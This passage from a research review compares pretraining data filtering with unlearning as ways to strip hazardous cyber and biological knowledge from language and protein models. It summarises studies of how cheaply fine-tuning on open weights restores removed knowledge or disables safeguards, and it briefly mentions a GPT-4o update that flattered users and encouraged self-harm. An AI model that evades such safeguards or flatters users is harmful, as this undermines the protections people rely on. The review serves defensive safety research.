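The version that kept the data scored 57.2 points more than Kimi K3, and removing the data cut that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of the tasks. A harder test might have revealed a bigger gap, because a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to score higher.

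Even so, most of the improvement remained. The most likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as ordinary programming. In Barez and colleagues' terms, hacking is more a capability than a body of knowledge. A model has to read unfamiliar code, form an idea of what is wrong, test it and try again, and training on harmless programming tasks improves all of these skills.

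These figures don't prove that a model inferred what its developer had left out. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the company didn't pretrain a new model on a filtered corpus. K3.1 Pro probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The filter may also have missed some security material in the later stages of training.

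The test gave the model much of what it needed. Maier writes that the model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model inferred missing facts during training. It may have combined older security knowledge with better programming skills and long reasoning about the code it was given. The comparison shows how much the removed data added to everything else the model had, but not which of these made up for the missing data.

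One of the two sources of offensive skill that Moonshot identified was practice on security tasks, so the case doesn't clearly support Maier's conclusion that the skill emerges from general training data. Moonshot also wanted to avoid an open model that pushed the limits of hacking ability, not to remove the skill altogether, and it said the released version remained behind the best closed models.

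The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach by another developer, who excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance on attacks from the training data. The developer also trained the model to refuse harmful requests about cyberattacks. The report calls the model's ability to attack software without human help "competent but clearly bounded". Because the developer used both measures, this result can't show how much the filtering limited that ability.

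### Whether inference favours unlearning

The inference argument favours unlearning only if unlearned models infer less than filtered models do, or lose more of what they inferred.

Filtered and unlearned models both train on the clues that a filter leaves behind, so unlearning that only cancels the influence of particular documents can't do better than a perfect filter. Unlearning that targets a capability, such as RMU or circuit breaking, could do better because it may disrupt what the model inferred as well as what it read.

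This would work only if the inferred knowledge produced activations similar to those on the texts used for unlearning. Suppose a model had learned facts about City 50337, a code name for Paris, and a developer used RMU to make it forget Paris, with articles that mention Paris by name. RMU might also scramble the model's answers about City 50337, or it might leave them alone because the code name never appeared in the forget set. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model connects the code name to its existing idea of the city, which gives some reason to expect the activations to overlap. But they didn't test unlearning, and the vectors they found were less similar to the obvious ones than their hypothesis would suggest.

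The same hypothesis is also an argument against unlearning. The models in *Connecting the Dots* had read about Paris before they saw any clues, so they are more like unlearned models than filtered ones. If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, the model still has a detailed idea of the subject, and a few clues in later training may be enough for it to recover that idea. A filtered model would have to build the idea from its parts. The strongest evidence for out-of-context reasoning therefore counts at least as much against unlearning as against filtering.

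When a model reasons while answering a question, RMU or circuit breaking may disrupt it once the text turns to the forbidden subject, but the model could make some progress by reasoning about harmless parts of the problem separately. With a skill like hacking, those parts are ordinary programming, and unlearning that disrupted them would make the model worse for its normal users. Filtering has the same problem because the dangerous and useful skills overlap.

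A model's ability to infer what was filtered out therefore gives unlearning an advantage only if unlearning targets the capability, works on inferred as well as memorised knowledge, and has a lasting effect. Separately, a filter that misses many dangerous texts because of labelling errors may leave more knowledge in the model than unlearning does, even if the model infers nothing.

### An experiment that would settle it

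Researchers could adapt Dai and colleagues' method to compare filtering and unlearning directly. They would choose a harmless subject and identify which texts state its facts and which only hint at them. An invented subject, such as the railway timetable of a fictional island, would be best for a first test, because the researchers would write every document about it and so would know that the filter had missed nothing. Some pages would give the timetable, while letters and diaries would mention only that someone had caught the last train or waited an hour for a connection.

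They would then prepare two versions of the corpus, one without the hints and one without an equal amount of random text. For each version, they would train one model with the timetable pages filtered out and another on everything, and then apply unlearning to the second. If $S_m$ is the score on timetable questions after method $m$, the contribution of the hints is

$$I_m = S_m(\text{random text removed}) - S_m(\text{hints removed}).$$

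A clearly larger $I_m$ for filtering would be a reason to prefer unlearning, provided that both methods left the models' other abilities equally intact. If $I_m$ were about the same for both, inference would not be a reason to prefer either method.

Each model should answer once immediately and once after reasoning in writing, to help separate what it inferred during training from what it can work out when asked. Fine-tuning the unlearned model briefly on unrelated text would then show whether unlearning had removed the inferred timetable or only hidden it. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*.

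An invented timetable doesn't follow from general principles, so a second test would need a real subject that does. Soap-making is one example, because a model might work it out from ordinary chemistry. The researchers couldn't be sure of finding every text about soap-making, but they could compare the result with that of the timetable test, where they knew they had filtered out every relevant text.

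Each subject would require four pretraining runs at each model size. For models like those of O'Brien and colleagues, the four runs would take about 20 days on the machines they used.

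## How much other ability each method costs

Another objection in the 2024 footnote is that filtering may harm a model's general ability if it removes too much text. Critics make a similar complaint about unlearning, but the two complaints often concern different abilities.

Suppose a hotel chain wants a booking assistant that knows nothing about casino gambling. Removing the subject could reduce the assistant's general ability, such as writing emails, or its adjacent knowledge, such as probability or the rules of bridge. The assistant might also fail to refuse a guest's question about gambling because it no longer recognises the subject. Developers who remove a dangerous subject usually also train the model to refuse questions about it, and a model may need to know something about a danger to recognise it.

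General benchmarks mostly detect broad losses of ability. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a 20-point drop in virology would lower the average by only about a third of a point.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on unfiltered text, and the other on text without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. This isolates the effect of what the filter removed, but it doesn't measure any ability lost by training on fewer documents. That loss could affect a developer who already uses every good document and can't replace the ones a filter discards.

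To choose a filter, Chen and colleagues built six classifiers and tested most of them on harmless and harmful documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, scored highest at 0.96 but cost too much to run over a whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

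Chen and colleagues also tried using the two classifiers together. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on harmful questions than the unfiltered models. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in the classifier test. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter will work.

With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would score 25 percent, so Chen and colleagues compared the margins above that:

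$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67.$$

The filtered model's margin over guessing was 33 percent smaller than the unfiltered model's, with a range of 25 to 41 percent at the extremes of the stated uncertainty. The absolute difference is small, at 2.9 fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

Chen and colleagues' filter did not significantly lower scores on MMLU, prose or computer code. When they made it stricter, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some settings and falling at others.

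The experiment shows that a developer can remove a little dangerous knowledge with almost no loss of other ability. It is weaker evidence about removing most of that knowledge, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and Chen and colleagues describe its size only as "medium". O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed more knowledge and lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

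### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured how much good text a document filter discards. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the adjacent knowledge to keep. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the corpus as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore has to discard a lot of non-medical text or leave many medical passages in place.

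Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still processes medical words as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never processes the word at all. This hides more from the model but leaves gaps in the sentences.

Either way, someone has to decide which tokens are medical, and no large corpus comes with such labels. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. This tool splits the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. They used language models to describe the features and pick out 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were four standard deviations above their average there. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens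 with any medical feature active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical and not only its last word.

Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens from that sample. The classifier needs the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, so they built it on a pair of small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, the general-purpose model behind O'Brien and colleagues' lenient filter.

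One comparison used models of 521 million parameters, trained on corpora from which between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens had been filtered. At any given loss on medical articles, token filtering left the models with a lower loss on biology articles than document filtering did, so it removed as much knowledge of medicine while preserving more knowledge of biology.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

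Rathi and Radford also trained a series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the unfiltered models, loss on medical text falls as training computation $C$ grows, roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha}.$$

The slowdown from filtering is $C_f/C_b$, where $C_f$ is the computation used to train a filtered model and $C_b$ is the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The curve of loss against computation for unfiltered models gives $C_b$. For the largest model with token removal, the slowdown was more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

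Loss falls slowly with computation, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in computation. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, for example, 7,000 times less computation would raise the loss by only about 56 percent. The 7,000-fold figure doesn't mean that the filtered model knows 7,000 times less, or that teaching it medicine would take 7,000 times as long.

The figure also seems to lie outside the range that Rathi and Radford tested. In models trained the way theirs were, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so their smallest model used about 1/900 as much computation as their largest. A model that used 1/7,000 as much would be smaller than any they tested, so the exact figure is less reliable than the trend.

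Extra computation improved the filtered models' medical predictions more slowly than the unfiltered models', so the slowdown grew with model size for both token and document filtering. This trend favours filtering, but Rathi and Radford warn that it may not continue. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

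Filtering reduced other abilities only slightly. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations, but only slightly below the unfiltered model in biology. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

This depended on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of them, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging far more text, and a large enough model will still learn most harmless subjects from what is left. But the more aggressive filters made models worse at everything, so the footnote was right that removing too much text does harm. How much a developer has to remove depends largely on how good the classifier is.

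### Whether a filtered model can respond properly

The filtered models answered medical questions despite their lack of medical knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one of them answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the same model answered that a cold involves temperatures below freezing. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the token-filtered models' answers ten to twenty times lower on correctness than the unfiltered model's. Fluent wrong answers about health can themselves do harm, so a developer would want such a model to decline these questions.

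Rathi and Radford tested whether models trained on filtered data could learn to refuse health questions. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried new examples of both. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked badly, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

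Token removal probably succeeded because it made the task easier. The model only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't, which doesn't require understanding medicine. But in a related test on small models, the filtered ones had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would probably struggle to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another. Refusal training also wouldn't make the model's medical answers correct.

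The result for document filtering deserves more attention because O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both filtered whole documents. O'Brien et al.'s main models had no chat training, so their experiments couldn't test whether filtering had made those models harder to teach to refuse.

### The argument for keeping some bad data

Some researchers think a model needs to see bad text to behave well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind WMDP, tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the corpus.

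Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Each concept has a direction, and the directions inevitably overlap. For concept $i$ with direction $v_i$, a vector of length one, they define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert.$$

If a corpus contains little toxic text, the model's direction for toxicity may lie close to those of unrelated concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb them too. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity from the activations more accurately when the training text included 4chan.

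Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting their activations away from toxicity while the models generated text. The table gives toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for prompts from the ToxiGen data set, and the loss on ordinary web text, which shows the damage to general ability. Lower is better for both.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
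| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost much less of its other ability. A common form of preference training also worked better on it, reducing toxicity to 27, compared with 39 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points. Raising the share of toxic text in the training data above about 10 percent made the steered model more toxic again.

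*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models complied with harmful requests. The researchers scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. All the models then went through the same kind of refusal training, followed by some fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to make models refuse less often. After this, a model trained on the full range of text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 percent for one trained only on documents with a score of 0.

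Adding harmful material back in a different form did much better. When Maini and colleagues included moderately harmful text that a language model had rewritten with explanations and context, compliance fell to 33.6 percent. Examples of refusals brought it down to 25.1 percent, and essays on why certain acts are wrong to 20 percent. They also warn that keeping only the safest text could deprive a model of historical knowledge. A filter for disturbing content may well remove accounts of lynchings or the Holocaust, which a model ought to know about.

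O'Brien and colleagues respond that these findings apply to tendencies, not to precise knowledge. The refusal tests on medicine offer some support for this and suggest a possible reason. A technical term that appears only in removed passages is unfamiliar to a model trained without them, whereas recognising toxicity means judging how someone uses familiar words, because almost every word in an insult also appears in polite text.

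The studies also define failure differently. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model complied with a request. A model that agreed to explain a poison but then talked about something unrelated, such as peer pressure, would fail their test, though it might satisfy a developer who wanted it not to know about poisons.

Still, O'Brien and colleagues offered their distinction as speculation after seeing the results, and the document-filtered model's poor refusals don't quite fit it. A direct test would start with one corpus, filter out toxic text for one model and a technical subject for another, and give both models the same refusal training.

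### What unlearning damages nearby

The better unlearning methods lower general benchmark scores about as little as filtering does. RMU lowered MMLU scores by at most two points in its original tests, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking had similarly minor effects on general ability. The losses are easier to see in subjects close to the target domain.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that making a model forget that the capital of France is Paris also weakened its memory that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84 percent as much. The training objective is only to make "Paris" less likely at the end of the sentence about France. A model can meet that objective by losing the fact about France, but also by losing its understanding of what a capital is, or of the grammar that makes a place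 name likely there. Unlearning dangerous biology probably disrupts ordinary biological concepts in the same way.

Unlearning seems to do more harm to knowledge that the model represents similarly to the material being removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after unlearning and found that they changed most on retained examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) explains the intuition that if two subjects share much of their structure inside the network, removing one without damaging the other should be harder. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method but not the model, so they couldn't separate this effect from others. The same overlap that makes toxicity hard to steer away in a clean model would also make it hard to preserve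 a model's knowledge of biology while removing its knowledge of virology.

A retain set helps preserve only the abilities it covers. For example, the Wikipedia articles RMU used didn't protect knowledge of introductory virology. Multiple-choice tests may miss some of these losses, because a model may still be able to pick the right option from a list after it has lost the ability to write a coherent paragraph on the subject. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) therefore uses a language model to turn keywords from the forget set into harmless open-ended questions, and compares the answers before and after unlearning.

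Damage can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In an example from *RA$^2$* (2026), a model changed with RMU correctly answered "chlorophyll" when asked which pigment makes plants green. When the researchers put a note before the question saying that the prompt came from a review of biosecurity risks and that no operational instructions were needed, the model replied "This is a saaaa". A model changed with a version of RMU that adds adversarial training also broke down after the note, while a model changed by gradient ascent produced gibberish with and without it.

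One example can't show how often this happens, but a biosecurity officer would run into this kind of fault every day, and a benchmark of plain questions would never reveal it. Filtering shouldn't cause it, because filtering doesn't train a model to fail when a text mentions pathogens.

Rathi and Radford applied RMU to their own models as a comparison, and the result suggests how severe the disruption can be. One model's loss on medical text rose to 10.73, three times that of the model with token removal. Picking tokens at random from their vocabulary of about 100,000 would give a loss of about $\ln(100{,}000)\approx 11.5$. Someone who knew no medicine could still predict many of the small words in medical articles, which consist largely of ordinary English, but the model changed with RMU could barely do so.

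### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Many dangerous subjects are hard to separate from useful ones because they involve the same concepts. For example, someone who understands encryption can hide stolen files or protect medical records. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark to test whether unlearning can remove the harmful use of a concept and keep the harmless one. The benchmark has 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, with one harmful and one harmless use in each pair.

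Kale and Harris first fine-tuned chat models on both halves, so that the models learned the harmful answers, and then tried four methods of unlearning the harmful half. A language model scored the answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and the answers to harmless ones for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Separation is the difference:

$$\text{separation}=\text{helpfulness}-\text{harmfulness}.$$

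A model that refuses everything would score about zero, as would one that helps with everything. Kale and Harris also fine-tuned two models for reference, one on the harmless half alone and one on harmless answers plus refusals of the harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. SimNPO and UNDIAL are unlearning methods that work on the model's outputs. SimNPO penalises harmful answers, and UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

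| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU did best of the unlearning methods but got only half the separation of the model that had never trained on the harmful answers. About half of that gap comes from harmful answers that RMU failed to suppress and half from lower helpfulness. Some of the helpfulness was lost before unlearning, when the model trained on both halves. RMU then lowered it from 0.59 to 0.52. Gradient ascent made the model almost as harmless as the reference model, but it also removed most of the model's usefulness.

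The results also varied with the concept. On Llama, all four methods separated the uses of encryption well but those of automation badly. On a small Qwen model, three of the four did especially well on automation. So a developer can't assume that a method that worked for one concept will work for another, or for the same concept in a different model.

RMU did better on larger Qwen models, with its separation rising from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. Kale and Harris didn't train the reference models at the two larger sizes, so nobody knows whether RMU's separation was getting closer to theirs.

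The result for the model trained only on the harmless half supports filtering, but that model only partly resembles a filtered one. Kale and Harris kept the harmful answers out of fine-tuning, but the underlying Llama model had already gone through ordinary pretraining, including any material on fraud and hacking. They also knew exactly which examples were harmful, which people filtering real training data don't. The benchmark leaves out catastrophic subjects such as bioterrorism, and its questions closely follow the training examples. Kale and Harris also ran all the unlearning methods with the same untuned settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

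### Whether the cost separates the two methods

Loss of general ability is little reason to prefer unlearning over filtering. Filters that removed a few percent of a corpus, or most of the text on one subject, left scores on general tests almost unchanged, and so did the best unlearning methods. The footnote's warning applies to filters that remove a large share of the text, and a developer with a reasonable classifier doesn't need to remove that much.

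Both methods damage knowledge related to the target, but the evidence so far suggests that filtering damages less. Filtering does harm mainly by discarding harmless text by mistake, and better labels reduce those mistakes. Unlearning damages whatever the model represents in a similar way to the target, and the damage may appear only when a prompt mentions the unlearned subject. However, the studies used different models and removed different amounts of knowledge, so they don't show how much other biology a model would lose under each method if both left it equally ignorant of virology. Filtering out tokens made it easier to teach models to refuse harmful requests, while filtering out whole documents made it harder. No one has run the same refusal test on an unlearned model.

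A first comparison could require little new training, because Rathi and Radford have already trained filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. Researchers could apply RMU or circuit breaking to the unfiltered models and stop when their loss on medical text matches that of the filtered ones. They could then test how much biology each model had kept, using both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, with and without a medical note at the start of the prompt.

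The largest models of known size that were pretrained on filtered data in these studies have 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has more than 400 times as many. Small models can't write long programs or carry out research, so they can't be used to test whether filtering weakens those abilities. A test would take at least two models with tens of billions of parameters, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Both would get normal chat training, and unlearning would be applied to a copy of the unfiltered model.

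## How well each kind of removal survives further training

Filtering and the better unlearning methods both leave a model's general ability almost intact, so the choice between them depends largely on whether the removed knowledge stays removed. In most published tests on language models, filtering has lasted longer than unlearning, though how much longer varies between tests. However, an October 2026 study of protein models found that retraining with little compute could undo even a thorough filter.

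### Why access to the weights matters

A company that offers a model only through its own service keeps the weights (the model's parameters). If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it still runs the training itself, so it can inspect the data and test the result.

The company can also withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

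A company cannot control what people do with downloaded copies of its model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They think that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome. For an open model, durability therefore means how much money, time and skill it takes to restore the removed knowledge.

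Removal can be less durable in a closed model, but it still matters because the developer may train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models regained their biology knowledge after training on harmless encyclopedia articles. A company that relies on unlearning should therefore retest for the removed knowledge after each later round of training.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

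If a model can answer questions on a subject after further training on it, it may have kept the knowledge or may have learned it from that training. One way to find out is to ask about facts that the training didn't cover. Similarly, if someone who claims to have forgotten all their Italian takes a week of lessons about food and then also remembers the words for furniture, they hadn't forgotten those words.

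In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. A model that had lost the remaining facts couldn't work them out from the others, so any it recovered must have been hidden in the weights.

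They also gave a formal definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. The method has removed the answer completely if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization, for example, dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the parameters after perfect unlearning should look no different, apart from the chance variation in any training run.

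Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on false answers. Their main measure was

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the facts they had held back. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other knowledge nearly intact. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 percent, retraining still brought back most of the historical dates.

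The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65 percent on four-option questions, that rate would bring the unlearned model back to about 57 percent, which is still 80 percent of the original's margin over guessing.

The exception was a set of invented people with random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these facts was below 35 percent, close to guessing, after gradient ascent or training on false answers, but it was still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easier to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model will overestimate how well it works, though this evidence comes from only one data set.

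A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a method could hide each one in a different part of the network. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next.

### What unlearning has achieved since 2024

Deeb and Roger's figures describe the methods of 2024, and the best recent ones do much better on the same test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why the older methods failed. When a model processes text from the target domain, its activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, they estimate that an amount $T$ of retraining reverses a share of the change along that direction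 equal to roughly

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The share approaches 1 quickly where the variance is large, and slowly where it is small. Older unlearning methods mostly change the activations along the high-variance directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change.

Xiao and colleagues therefore leave these directions out of the unlearning calculation, so it acts only on the others. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They also combined MCU with CIR, which makes a similar correction at a different point in training. CIR comes from the paper in which forgetting France's capital weakened a model's memory of Spain's. The table gives their biology results as percentages of correct answers. "MLP Breaking" is a method similar to circuit breaking.

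| Method | MMLU | Biology before retraining | Biology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The best combination still left the model close to guessing after retraining and barely lowered its MMLU score. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU without CIR lowered RMU's score after retraining by only about one point. The comparison may also be unfair to RMU, which lost almost 20 points on MMLU here but at most two in its original tests, possibly because Xiao and colleagues did not find good settings for it.

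They were also testing their own defence. Casper and colleagues note that defences usually do far worse in outside tests than in the papers that introduce them. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared set of tests released three months before MCU, covered 21 open-weight models and found existing defences largely unsuccessful.

A method's score before retraining is a poor predictor of how well the removal lasts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models regained the most accuracy after retraining when they had been treated with the methods that scored best beforehand. On the Zephyr model, RMU had brought accuracy close to chance, and retraining raised it by 28 points. But a rising score doesn't always mean that the removed knowledge has returned. In one case, the score rose because the model had broken down generally and further training partly repaired it.

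Other recent additions to unlearning also look promising. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports an add-on that reduced how much removed knowledge returned under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, for every method the paper combined it with. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes another addition. After retraining on 60 samples, a model with ordinary unlearning answered 63 percent of the biology questions, compared with 36 percent for a model with the extra protection. But this is a very small test, and anyone able to collect 60 samples could probably collect more.

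### The study of protein models

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models still scored below the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens of retraining. The main evidence that filtering may not always last this well comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden ones from the rest of the chain. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on both filtered and unfiltered data. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 percent of the entries.

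The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, as intended, while their loss on other proteins hardly changed. The effect grew with model size. One test measured the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the models' rankings of mutations and laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases. Larger models therefore didn't make up for the missing data by inference, at least up to the largest size tested.

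But the loss was cheap to reverse through retraining. For the largest model, it took $47 to $79 of computing to match the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences, and roughly $16 to $23 to match its predictions about mutations. Retraining slightly worsened the model's predictions for other proteins. The cost was three to six times as high at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

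A filter can meet Shah and colleagues' standard for complete removal even if undoing it costs only 80 dollars. Apart from anything the filter missed, these models never had the capability, so the 80 dollars pays for teaching the subject to a model that already knows a lot about proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for fewer steps than the original models of this type. They expect that longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. They measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

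### Why biological models may differ

Protein models and language models don't differ much in the computing cost of retraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about 50 dollars, assuming that the reported 17 hours covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be closer to 170 dollars. Both sums are small, although the retraining recovered only part of the lost capability.

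The larger difference is probably in the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text on a dangerous subject to cost far more than the computing. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding data because most of the data that matters for protein models is already public. If both are right, computing makes up most of the cost for a protein model but only a small part for a language model.

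Biological models may also have less to relearn, because viral proteins consist of the same amino acids as the other proteins in the training data and obey the same physics. In 2025, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reported that fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a filtered model may already contain useful signals about the excluded viruses. Maiwald and colleagues found less of this kind of transfer. When they removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models had apparently needed direct examples to learn about them.

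Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a narrow topic. But in the protein study, the effect of filtering didn't last even though the filter covered all viruses, which is a broad category. Perhaps filtering lasts better when the model can infer less of the removed subject from what it keeps.

Protection also depends more on filtering in biology. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 95 percent of notable frontier language models have some safeguard, but only 1.4 percent of notable specialised biological models do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering open biological models slows or deters misuse but does not block it, and that undoing the filtering has historically taken time and skill. The dollar cost of undoing it does not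 account for that skill. If coding agents can supply the skill, filtering will deter fewer people.

### Results that seem to conflict

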